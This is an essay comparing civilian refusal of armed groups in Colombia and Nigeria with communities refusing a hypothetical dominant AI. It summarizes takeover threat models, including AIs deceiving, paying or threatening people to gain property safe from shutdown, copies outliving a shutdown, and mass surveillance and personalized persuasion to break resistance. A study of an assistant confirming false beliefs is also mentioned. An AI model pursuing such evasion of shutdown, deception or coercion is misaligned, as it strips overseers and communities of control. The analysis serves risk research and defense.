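Aid can also give a government a way to punish refusal. In the Colombian town of Micoahumado, residents used European Union funds and support from a regional peace organization to set up "humanitarian spaces." They declared themselves a third party in the war and negotiated with armed groups over the treatment of civilians. The national authorities responded by temporarily freezing all foreign aid to the region. The residents continued their efforts, which suggests their commitment did not depend entirely on the money.

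### Phones, satellite images and drones

Communities increasingly protect themselves with technology as well. For *Technology For Civilian Self-Protection*, Kaplan and Rhoads (2025) interviewed people about how Colombia's Indigenous Guard and the White Helmets, a civilian movement in Syria, use technology. They identify nine main uses, including early warning, coordination, documenting abuses and answering false claims. Some of these speed up what people did before, as when a phone message replaces a messenger on foot. Others, such as countering a rumor spreading online, would be nearly impossible without the technology.

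A warning helps only if people can get away or someone comes to their aid. In Cajibío, Cauca, the Indigenous leader María Ovidia Palechor and her husband, James Flor, promoted an initiative called "Territory of Peace." After a bomb killed 20 people on a bus in April 2026, Palechor publicly documented what the community needed for its protection and appealed to the state Ombudsman's office. On September 1, the couple were shot dead in their home (Sánchez-Garzoli 2026, *Colombia*). The Indigenous Guard had more success on September 20, when armed men stopped two members of Congress on the road from Toribío but withdrew after guards arrived.

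Kaplan and Rhoads warn that technology can also expose people to surveillance and misinformation. In 2025, armed groups in several Colombian regions inspected residents' phones, according to a report that Sánchez-Garzoli summarizes. Warnings about troop movements on a phone could look like proof of spying. Nonviolent Peaceforce (2025) also lists doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and AI-driven disinformation as dangers. A forged message could get a village leader killed by making them look like an informer.

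Technology can make neutrality less believable even when nobody misuses it. McDonald (2025) argues that digital connectivity is changing the threat civilian informants pose to armed forces. A farmer with a phone can report a patrol in seconds, so commanders have more reason to worry about farmers who say they are neutral. Mongabay's *The Indigenous guardians shielding Colombia's Amazon* (2025) describes guards who monitor their land with GPS and satellite images and produce data that government agencies can use. This may help them defend the forest, but an armed group could consider it informing. At least 70 Indigenous guardians were killed in Colombia between 2014 and 2024, though nothing links those deaths to the technology.

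The state can also endanger people by collecting information about them. In September 2026, the Indigenous council of Cauca (CRIC) rejected a draft decree that would create a national database of Indigenous Guards. The council warned that the state could use it to watch, stigmatize or prosecute the guards, and objected to making state protection conditional on handing over the information. If the database leaked, armed groups could use it too.

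According to the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS, 2026), communities in the Colombian municipality of Tumaco reported in 2018 that armed groups were using drones to monitor coca crops, and in 2019 the military stopped two drones carrying explosives there. A group that can watch fields and trails from the air needs fewer informers, so villagers lose some of the leverage they had from keeping quiet.

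### Community militias in northeastern Nigeria

Local leadership and cohesion also seem to matter when people protect themselves with weapons. Buba et al. did field research on militias in the war between the Nigerian state and the jihadist group Boko Haram. They wanted to know why some militias protected civilians while others failed and seemed only to provoke more rebel violence.

They found that communities with strong leaders and close ties usually started their own militias and kept control of the members, and that these militias protected people effectively. In communities less able to act together, state forces often imposed a militia. Residents struggled to control its members, and it did little to stop the rebels. The researchers conclude that the capacities that make neutrality possible can also help a community fight.

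The comparison has a weakness, since state forces may have imposed militias in the places that were already hardest to defend. Even a militia with local roots can become dangerous, as Naparama did in Mozambique. CIVIC's *To Defend or Harm?* traces the region's Civilian Joint Task Force to Maiduguri, where it formed in mid-2013 in response to the war. Agbiboa found the same two problems there: revenge attacks on civilians, and defenders who turned on their own communities.

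These militias cooperated with the army rather than refusing every armed actor, but they show a risk for outsiders who want to strengthen refusal. A program that makes a village more cohesive also makes it better at forming a militia, and the villagers may decide to form one instead of refusing to cooperate.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would start with a list of every community in a contested region, made before anyone knew which ones would refuse or survive. *Community self-protection in Colombia* (Arias López et al., 2025) cites a count of more than 1,900 peace initiatives in the country between 1985 and 2016. Researchers could use records of such initiatives to find those that failed and were forgotten as well as the famous successes, but they would also need communities that never organized. At the outset, they would record each community's institutions,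 beliefs and past losses, and where the local armed groups got their food, money and information.

Researchers could randomly assign outside help rather than refusal itself. If more communities asked for support than an organization could serve at once, a lottery would be a fair way to decide who went first. Some communities could get help with settling disputes, others accompaniment, and others both. Researchers would record which ones went on to refuse armed groups and in what form. To detect whether violence moved to other villages, they could help most of the villages in some valleys and only a few in others, again chosen at random, and count deaths in the villages that got no help.

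The researchers would have to follow people, not just places, for perhaps ten years. Otherwise they would lose track of everyone who fled, including the survivors of destroyed villages. They would also need the date of each death, to see whether early reprisals killed more people than refusal later saved.

Such a study would have to be very large, because killings are rare in most villages and often come in massacres. Suppose villages without help lose an average of two people over the study and help cuts this to 1.5. If each death were independent, the study would need about 110 villages in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If massacres made the variance ten times as large, the study would need about 1,100 in each group. That is close to the size of Tuungane and about 15 times the number of communities that received ComunPaz. If the benefit came only through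 refusal and half the villages that got help chose not to refuse, the average effect would be half as large and the study would need roughly four times as many villages.

A trial of this size in a war zone may never be possible, and offering help could make a village a target. Researchers may instead have to look for natural experiments. For example, an accompaniment organization might lose a grant and have to withdraw its observers from some villages for reasons unrelated to the danger there. If killings then rose in those villages but not in similar ones where observers stayed, this would be good evidence that the observers had been saving lives.

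## Whether a dominant AI would need human cooperation

A village can bargain with an armed group that needs its food, labor or silence. Whether people could bargain this way with a dominant AI depends largely on what the AI would need from them. A *dominant AI* here means a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems, that has more power over a society than any government, army or company and has goals its makers did not intend. The definition includes unintended goals because refusing an AI that did what its owners wanted would amount to refusing the owners.

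In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales summarizes why some people take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. Developers do not yet know how to give an AI exactly the goals they want. Money, computing power and security are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goals might try to get them.

No AI is dominant today, and nobody has tested whether communities could refuse to cooperate with one. The claims about AI below therefore rest on forecasts, economic data and a mathematical model, and the comparisons with civil war are inferences.

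### What people supply now

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, described in early 2026 what a population of AIs would have to do if every person suddenly died. To keep running, the AIs would have to maintain and repair power plants, data centers and the machines inside them. To make more copies of themselves, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations.

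| What the AI would need | What people do now | What might replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run and fix the machines in chip factories | Robots, and AI trained on the workers' know-how |
| Electricity | Operate power plants and repair lines | Automated plants and maintenance robots |
| Buildings | Construct and wire data centers | Construction robots |
| Materials | Mine, refine and transport them | Self-driving machinery |
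| Legal authority | Own property, sign contracts and hold bank accounts | Legal rights for AIs, or a few cooperative owners |
| Enforcement | Serve as police, soldiers and officials | Drones and other automated weapons |

Data centers could use more than half a million metric tons of copper and 75,000 tons of silicon a year by 2030, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025).

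*AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) reports that the current shortage of skilled workers could slow new data centers despite billions of dollars in funding. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) found that data center projects are also pushing up wages in the skilled trades. This is good evidence that AI depends on human labor today. But higher wages make it more profitable to automate the work, so the shortage may help end that dependence.

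### How long people might remain necessary

Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep running and copying itself indefinitely with no people left. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. AI would first have to become capable of doing all the necessary work, and companies would then have to put it in charge of that work. Cotra expects the second step to take no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would profit from automating their own operations.

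In a debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a very different forecast from Cotra's. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, though the company behind them has grown a lot and the robots seemed to need no major breakthrough. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. They lack the touch and precision of human hands, and a robot isn't worth much if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow.

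He also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do. A very advanced AI might also skip today's robots and develop tiny biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way to replace people, but he thinks this could take decades.

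*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the most detailed case for rapid change. Binder assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do and argues that it could then operate robots too. He estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if it replaced labor costing $30 an hour. The estimate leaves out repairs, which are one of Lee's main concerns.

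Binder then uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, because it could build its own workers. Getting there would take longer, since few of the robots exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double.

These calculations show how quickly machines could multiply once they no longer needed people. They are much less useful for predicting when that point will come, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about. Binder himself thinks current systems are not close to doing all human cognitive work.

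For a community considering refusal, how many people the AI still needs may matter more than when it will need nobody. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted. She points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with a few coerced or willing helpers. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher for a long time, partly because the work is spread across many places, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile to fix what the robots can't.

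The fewer people a dominant AI needed, the closer refusal would have to be to unanimous. The Vietcong had a similar advantage when they needed only one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet.

### A model of what being needed is worth

Even if an AI needs people, it may not treat them well. Mohseni (2026) studies this problem with a game-theoretic model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, it means people are better off than they were before AI, and the AI is better off than it would be without people.

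In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least enough to maintain their labor, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, its output falls to a fraction of its full level, called its independence. An AI with an independence of 50 percent can produce half as much without people as with them. The model also includes the AI's alignment, which is how much weight it gives to human well-being compared with its own goal.

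Theorem 1 covers an AI that gives human well-being no weight at all. Such an AI will share resources only if it produces more by doing so. Both sides can therefore benefit only when

independence < 1 − the share people need.

People need a share large enough both to make them as well off as they were before AI and to keep them working.

Suppose people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before, and the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources and full human help. If its independence is 50 percent, it can produce 50 units without that help. Giving people 40 percent of the resources in return for their help leaves it with 60 units, so both sides gain. If its independence is 80 percent, it can produce 80 units alone but at most 67 after giving people the third they need, so it has no reason to agree. Both sides can gain only if its independence is below two-thirds. Making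 the AI a hundred times more productive would not change this, because its output with and without people would grow by the same factor.

People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI's output. In the example with 80 percent independence, suppose they could destroy 20 units in a conflict. The AI would do better to give people what they need, because it would end up with 67 units rather than the 60 it would have after fighting. But if its possible output grew to 10,000 units and people could still destroy only 20, it would prefer to fight, because it would have 7,980 units after a fight and at most 6,667 after sharing.

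The theorem shows when a good bargain is possible, but not that people will get one. In the example with 50 percent independence, the AI would rather give people 5 percent of the resources than 40, if 5 percent were enough to keep them working. Mohseni shows that an AI with overwhelming bargaining power would give people only what it took to keep them working or to get them to accept the deal. The FARC's rule in Caquetá is a rough parallel, because the group needed coca farmers and still told them what to do.

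Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, they can stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Under the model's standard formula for human well-being, an AI with a capability of 10 would need an alignment of at least 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a capability of 1,000, the minimum rises to about 0.998. These numbers depend on the units Mohseni chose, so the upward trend is more informative than the exact values.

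### Why one supplier has little leverage

Theorem 1 treats humanity as a single party. In Theorem 8, several identical groups of people can each supply what the AI needs, and it buys from whichever asks for least. If one group asks for more than it would get with no deal, another can gain by asking for slightly less. The groups undercut each other until the chosen supplier is no better off than it would be with no deal, however badly the AI needs the service.

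An AI's ability to replace human workers also limits what people can achieve by refusing to cooperate. If ten towns each did a tenth of the power line maintenance an AI needed, and its own robots could do 20 percent of that work, the AI could manage without any two of the towns.

| Towns that refuse | Service from the other towns | Robots can add | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | None |
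| 2 | 80% | 20% | None |
| 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If only one or two towns refuse, they face all the risks of refusing without harming the AI. A third refusal begins to harm it, so each town would want to know that at least two others were going to join before it took the risk.

Even three towns are in a weak position if they bargain separately. The AI needs only one of them back to restore full service, so it can offer a small reward to whichever gives in first. If the three can commit to return together or not at all, the AI has to satisfy all of them. Such a coalition is the exception Mohseni allows to Theorem 8. It resembles the hundred households that sell food to a commander only through their council.

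The spare capacity could also come from other people. If two of ten towns refused, the other eight could replace their work by each doing 25 percent more. Similarly, the staffing company Kelly Services recommends that employers who can't find enough data center workers recruit from telecommunications and the utility grid, as Kalser (2026) reports in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*.

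Automation can create a large reserve of people who could replace those who refuse to cooperate. Binder considers an economy in which one task in 20 still needs a human. He argues that production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. By the same arithmetic, if 20 million people worked in such an economy before automation, it would at first need only a million of them. The other 19 million could all refuse without causing a shortage, and any who were willing to work could replace someone among the million who refused.

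How long a refusal would hurt the AI also depends on how quickly it could replace the people who refused. If it could build enough robots each year to cover another tenth of the service, a refusal by three towns would hurt it for only a year.

A supplier that nobody can replace has much more leverage. The IMF reports that China controls 80 to 90 percent of the world's refining of several critical materials. But only those who control the supply have this leverage, and everyone else may get nothing from it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 percent independent. When the AI is only half independent, the other 95 percent already need an alignment of 0.81 to be better off too. The two groups differ because the example assumes that the 95 percent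 have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

### What follows if an assumption is wrong

Mohseni proves the theorems, but whether they describe the future depends on assumptions about AI. Different conclusions fall if different assumptions fail.

| Assumption | If it is false | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI needs people less | People may keep their leverage indefinitely | The AI can still drive a hard bargain |
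| The damage people can do shrinks relative to the AI's output | The threat of damage may protect people permanently | The AI would still be better off without them |
| The AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's | It does not need near-perfect alignment | An independent AI with no alignment still gains by keeping everything |
| People lose something if bargaining fails | They stay as well off as before AI | The partnership still ends once the AI neither needs people nor cares about them |
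| AI variants that keep more resources spread faster | Alignment may last without constant penalties for misaligned variants | People without leverage still need the AI to be aligned |
| Suppliers compete with one another | They can bargain for part of the value they add | That value shrinks as the AI needs them less |

Cotra and Lee are really arguing about the first assumption. New kinds of work that only people can do might also keep appearing, in which case the AI's dependence on people need not end.

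Economic growth could help too. If AI made each unit of resources 20 times as useful to people, they would need only 5 percent of the total to be as well off as before. The turning point would then rise from two-thirds to 95 percent independence, as long as 5 percent was also enough to keep them working. But a fully independent AI with no alignment would not choose to give people even that 5 percent.

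Mohseni also considers whether law could protect people. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides would gain from continued trade. Mohseni replies that those gains disappear once the AI stops needing people, and that someone must then enforce the law against it. If the enforcer is another AI, people would depend on that AI's goals instead. Giving AIs legal rights would also remove one of their current reasons for needing people.

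This model's standard is demanding, because people who end up worse off than before AI might still be alive and running their own towns, which the founders of San José would have counted as a success.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022, the writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He imagined AIs that could do roughly what a person can do from a computer, while most arguments about AI takeover at the time involved a superintelligence that could outthink everyone or invent unstoppable weapons.

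He based his argument on how much more computing power it takes to train an AI than to run it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Its owner could then use the computers that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply further. He thought they could win if they worked together against people.

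Karnofsky recognized that people might unplug the AIs. He suggested that the AIs would look for property safe from shutdown, and that they might use persuasion, deception, payment or threats to get people to rent it for them. Human allies would own the buildings on paper, so the authorities might not notice. In this scenario, the AIs therefore need human cooperation most at the beginning, though from only a few people.

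AI Impacts, a research group, argued that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because it would soon lose electricity without people to run the power plants. This is a strong objection to the idea of sudden extinction, but it is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because he also counted enslaving or containing people as defeat, and captives could still run the plants.

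In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. People could in principle refuse to help, but they would first have to know what they were helping with.

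The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had lost control, an AI would not need to hurry and could keep them working until it had replaced them. Cotra likewise thinks AI could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. If so, an AI's dependence on people would not prevent a takeover, but people could still hurt the AI afterward by refusing to cooperate, until it had replaced them.

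Karnofsky also assumed that AIs would side with one another against people. Bales points out that if several AIs competed for power, people might ally with some of them. Similarly, a commander with a rival nearby has reason to be careful with a village, because the villagers might side with the rival.

### Whether a powerful AI would have to disempower people

Bales thinks many arguments about AI takeover confuse two kinds of power when they conclude that people will lose power because AI will gain it. *Power-to* is the ability to do things, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and patients gain healthy years. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. The usual argument that AI will seek power is about power-to, so it does not directly show that AI will rule people.

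A dominant AI might still control people to use their labor or to stop them from threatening it. Both reasons apply only within a range of ability that Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone." A weaker AI could not control people, and a much stronger one would gain little from their work and face little threat from them. AI might pass through this zone as it improved, or any AI strong enough to control people might already be too strong to need them.

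Refusal would probably have the most effect in the same zone, since people there still have something to withhold. It may also be most dangerous there, because the AI has a reason to break it.

Even then, force might not be the AI's best method, because people can retaliate and trade may bring in the same labor with less risk. Bales adds that an AI with limited goals, such as advising on a single stock trade, would have little reason to control a society. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI has vast abilities and nearly unlimited goals, but he considers the evidence for those assumptions speculative.

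An AI could also harm people without trying to rule them. If it wanted ever more land, energy and materials, it might take what people needed to live, whether or not they obeyed. Withholding labor would give them no leverage over an AI that had no use for it.

An AI with modest needs might leave people alone, as some Colombian armed groups rarely visited villages they didn't care about. Such a community could run its own affairs for a long time, but it would have nothing to bargain with if the AI later found a use for its land.

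## What would let communities refuse a dominant AI

Suppose a dominant AI still needed people to repair its power lines, and one town wanted to stop doing so. The townspeople would have to agree to refuse, trust one another to keep the agreement, feed themselves in the meantime and survive the AI's response. Villages in civil wars faced similar problems, and research on them suggests which conditions help. Applying any of these conditions to an AI is an inference. The armed groups studied were people who had to eat, sleep and walk between villages, and an AI would have none of these limits.

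### Institutions people value and obey

Arjona thinks people resist broad rule when they have trusted institutions to lose. An AI might weaken this motive by governing well. If it settled a boundary dispute in a minute, for free and more fairly than the village council, it might win support without threatening anyone. People could then lose their institutions because they stopped using them.

The Indigenous community in Puerto Gaitán saw the danger in a paramilitary commander's offers of help, but people might not see the same danger in an AI that settles disputes well and for free. To keep its own council working, a community would have to keep taking real disputes to the council and accept that some decisions would be slower and worse than the AI's.

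### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI tried to seize power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also cannot function without human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

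In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people earn wages and spend them. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to companies that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Workers would then be doing unusually well shortly before they lost their bargaining power, so they might see little reason to organize in time.

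Governments have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has helped people win schooling and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state," which lives on income such as oil revenue and can pay less attention to its citizens. Automated police and weapons would remove another restraint, since human officers sometimes refuse orders. Ideologies have also depended on people, so one that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AIs could keep spreading such an ideology without human believers.

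Repairing one of these systems can put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food. But they would then depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on taxing them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich but have little say in what the economy produces or what their governments do. In the worse one, AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Countries that limited AI to keep people in charge might fall behind, and the most powerful economies would then be those where people had the least power. By extension, a farming village that used no AI could lose its land to a richer buyer without anyone attacking it.

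Gradual disempowerment would be hard to refuse because it would come from millions of separate decisions by customers, companies and ministries, most of them sensible on their own. The council in Medio Atrato could go to a FARC commander who had just arrived and explain its statutes. Villagers facing gradual disempowerment would have nobody to send a delegation to and no obvious time to meet.

### Replies to the argument

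The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role, so Lee's doubts about robots weaken it too. If physical work takes another 50 years to automate, governments will still need workers and taxpayers for decades.

Institutions might also use that time to adapt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines how things could go wrong and what might stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that handing decisions to AI could erode human influence, but they point out that the loss would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way of taking the decisions back. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed better safety rules over time, but they caution that this shows only that institutions can improve, and that they may still do so too slowly.

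Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil states. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This fits Arjona's view that it matters what institutions people had before the new power arrived. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Governments also look after many people who produce little, such as the very old. They may do so partly out of decency, which would remain even if governments no longer needed people's labor. But pensioners can also vote, and most have relatives who work. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to count for less once officials rely on AI to draft and interpret the law and can stop protests before they grow.

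Countries could agree on common limits on AI so that none fell behind. Kulveit and colleagues support international coordination, along with taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Their case is strongest on governments, where oil states provide some evidence, and weaker on culture, where they rely mainly on an analogy with evolution.

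### Private communication and trust

People who plan to refuse need to talk before their ruler finds out. The leaders on the Carare River met secretly at night, and San José's farmers met in a church. An armed group needs an informer to learn about such meetings, and the informer may be lazy, mistaken or loyal to his neighbors. An AI with access to phones and cameras could monitor everyone at once.

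Early detection would also deprive people of safety in numbers. If an AI had faced the 400 guards who rescued Toribío's mayor, it could have identified the first ten volunteers and stopped them before the other 390 arrived. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will use AI to predict unrest and stop it before it can put pressure on anyone.

Personalized persuasion threatens unanimity even if each attempt usually fails. Suppose a hundred households agree to refuse and an AI sends each one a message written for it. If each household has a 1 percent chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that all hundred hold out is about 37 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, it is less than 1 percent. But even at 5 percent, a refusal that can survive ten defections has about a 99 percent chance of holding. Communities facing an AI would therefore do better with a plan that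 still works when a few people drop out. Real households are not independent, though, so one defection could set off others.

Some evidence suggests that people like being steered. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov 2026) summarizes a study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. The researchers looked for cases in which the assistant confirmed users' false beliefs, judged their relationships for them or made personal decisions on their behalf. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The assistant was not trying to break up a community, so the study is better evidence of people's willingness to defer than of what a hostile AI could do.

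Komissarov proposes teaching people to resist by letting them experience mild AI failures, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Researchers have tried a similar method against misinformation, showing 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users at roughly 5 cents per view. Viewers became better at recognizing those techniques. Komissarov acknowledges that the method is untested for AI, and recognizing a trick in a video is much easier than doubting an AI companion that has given good advice for years.

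Older methods might help more. The association on the Carare (ATCC) sent conciliators to check accusations in person before anyone acted on them. A town could likewise refuse to act on an alarming message until two people have confirmed it face to face, and make important decisions only at meetings where everyone leaves their phones outside. These rules would be slow and annoying, and would not stop an AI from finding a willing informer.

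### Independent food, power and money

San José could survive roadblocks because it grew its own food. An AI that ran a town's electricity, payments and medical supplies could cut off the whole town, or only the households that had refused, without a roadblock.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain how dependence can make even a legal right to switch off an AI nearly useless. An organization may have the authority to stop a system and physical access to the machines, yet be unable to act because nothing else can do the work. For example, a hospital might let an AI order its drugs and schedule its operations for ten years. The director would still have the right to shut it down at any time. But if the people who used to do this work have left and nobody kept their records, patients could die within days of a shutdown, so she will probably leave it on.

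The shutdown may also fail to stop the activity, because other copies may be running elsewhere and people or other software may already have acted on the system's instructions. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people must be able to find the dangerous process, see what it is doing and isolate it while essential services continue. They therefore recommend independent backups, alternative communications, people who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for switching over.

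A backup helps a community refuse an AI only if the backup does not rely on that AI. A second copy of the same AI makes a town's water service less vulnerable to ordinary breakdowns, but it does not let the town refuse the AI. A hand-operated pump does not help either if its spare parts come from a warehouse that the AI runs.

Rehearsals can determine whether a community's alternative to the AI works in practice. Suppose a town has enough food, fuel and medicine for 20 days, but restarting its water and power by hand takes 60 days because nobody has tried it. The town will have to give in after 20 days. If yearly practice cuts the restart to 15 days, the same supplies are enough. Practice would also reveal unnoticed dependencies, such as a valve that opens only with a password. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that success in exercises and small emergencies may not carry over to a much larger disruption,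 when neighboring towns need the same fuel and engineers.

Fallback systems cost money every year but seem useless in most years. A town that pays people to practice running the waterworks by hand will have higher taxes than a town that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people toward the cheaper choice. It is hardest to persuade people to pay for a fallback before anyone needs it, even though that is the best time to build one.

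Even an excellent fallback would protect a town only from losing services. It would not stop an AI that was willing to use force.

### Outsiders who can punish abuse

Unarmed observers in Colombia rely on potential attackers fearing punishment by someone more powerful. By definition, a dominant AI has more power than any government, so a community would need a different kind of ally. A rival AI might be strong enough, though its human allies would then depend on its goals. If the dominant AI still needed workers elsewhere, they might also help by threatening to strike, as in Galtung's chain of nonviolence.

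Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AIs. A refusing community could use such a delegate to investigate abuses that people were too slow to notice. But if the delegate shared a model, data or infrastructure with the AI it was watching, the two might fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about safety checks in general, concluding that their number means little if they share weaknesses.

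Outsiders also need to know what happened. The journalist Webb Miller could report the beatings of Gandhi's followers because he saw them and readers believed him. An AI that controlled communications could block such a report or surround it with convincing forgeries. Witnesses who traveled in person and were already known to people abroad might be harder to discredit.

An AI that needed the cooperation of many towns might restrain itself even without outside punishment, because abusing one town could turn the others against it. It could also conclude that destroying one town would frighten the others into obeying. Armed groups have done both, and civil wars give little basis for predicting which an AI would choose.

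### Resisting selective rewards

An AI could tempt individual community members far more precisely than the FARC did in Caño Mochuelo. It might offer one family treatment for a sick child, another relief from its debts, and a third a job for a son, without any of them knowing about the other offers.

Sharing rewards would be less harsh than expelling the people who accept them. If a hundred households have agreed to divide any payment equally, a family that takes a $10,000 bribe keeps only $100, and the AI would have to spend $1 million to leave that family with $10,000. This works only if people find out about the payment, and it doesn't work for rewards that can't be divided, such as medical treatment for a child. Parents would probably break with a community that asked them to turn down such treatment, and perhaps they would be right to.

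Regular payments can work like bribes if someone can cut off individuals. An income that everyone receives under a fixed rule gives the payer less power over each household than one that an official or an AI can withdraw at will. A town planning to refuse would also want a common fund, like a union's strike fund, for residents who lost their income.

### Local opposition to data centers

Americans who oppose data centers near their homes are a limited present-day case of refusal. They are withholding land and consent from companies, and no AI rules them. They can also go to court or vote without risking their lives, and many worry more about water or electricity bills than about AI.

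Fortune (2026) reported in May that local opposition had blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in 2025, citing Data Center Watch, a tracker run by 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives a higher number for the next three months alone, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the tracker's count for the spring. For the summer, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives figures from a different tracker, Relae, which counted only cancellations.

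| Period | Projects | Planned investment | What the tracker counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled (Data Center Watch) |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) |
| July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled (Relae) |

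Relae's count of 16 leaves out delays, so the drop does not mean that opposition collapsed. By its count, cancellations more than doubled from seven in the same months of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 canceled projects, formally denying seven and blocking four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. This supports the idea that refusal needs institutions people obey, but here the companies had to obey them too. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have begun to fight back and have already won some disputes.

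Refusals have not stopped the industry from growing. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction reached a record in the first half of 2026 and that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia in building. Some blocked projects have probably moved to more willing places, but the trackers' totals do not show how many. Opposition is only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a forecast that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, and lists power limits and shortages of grid equipment among the reasons.

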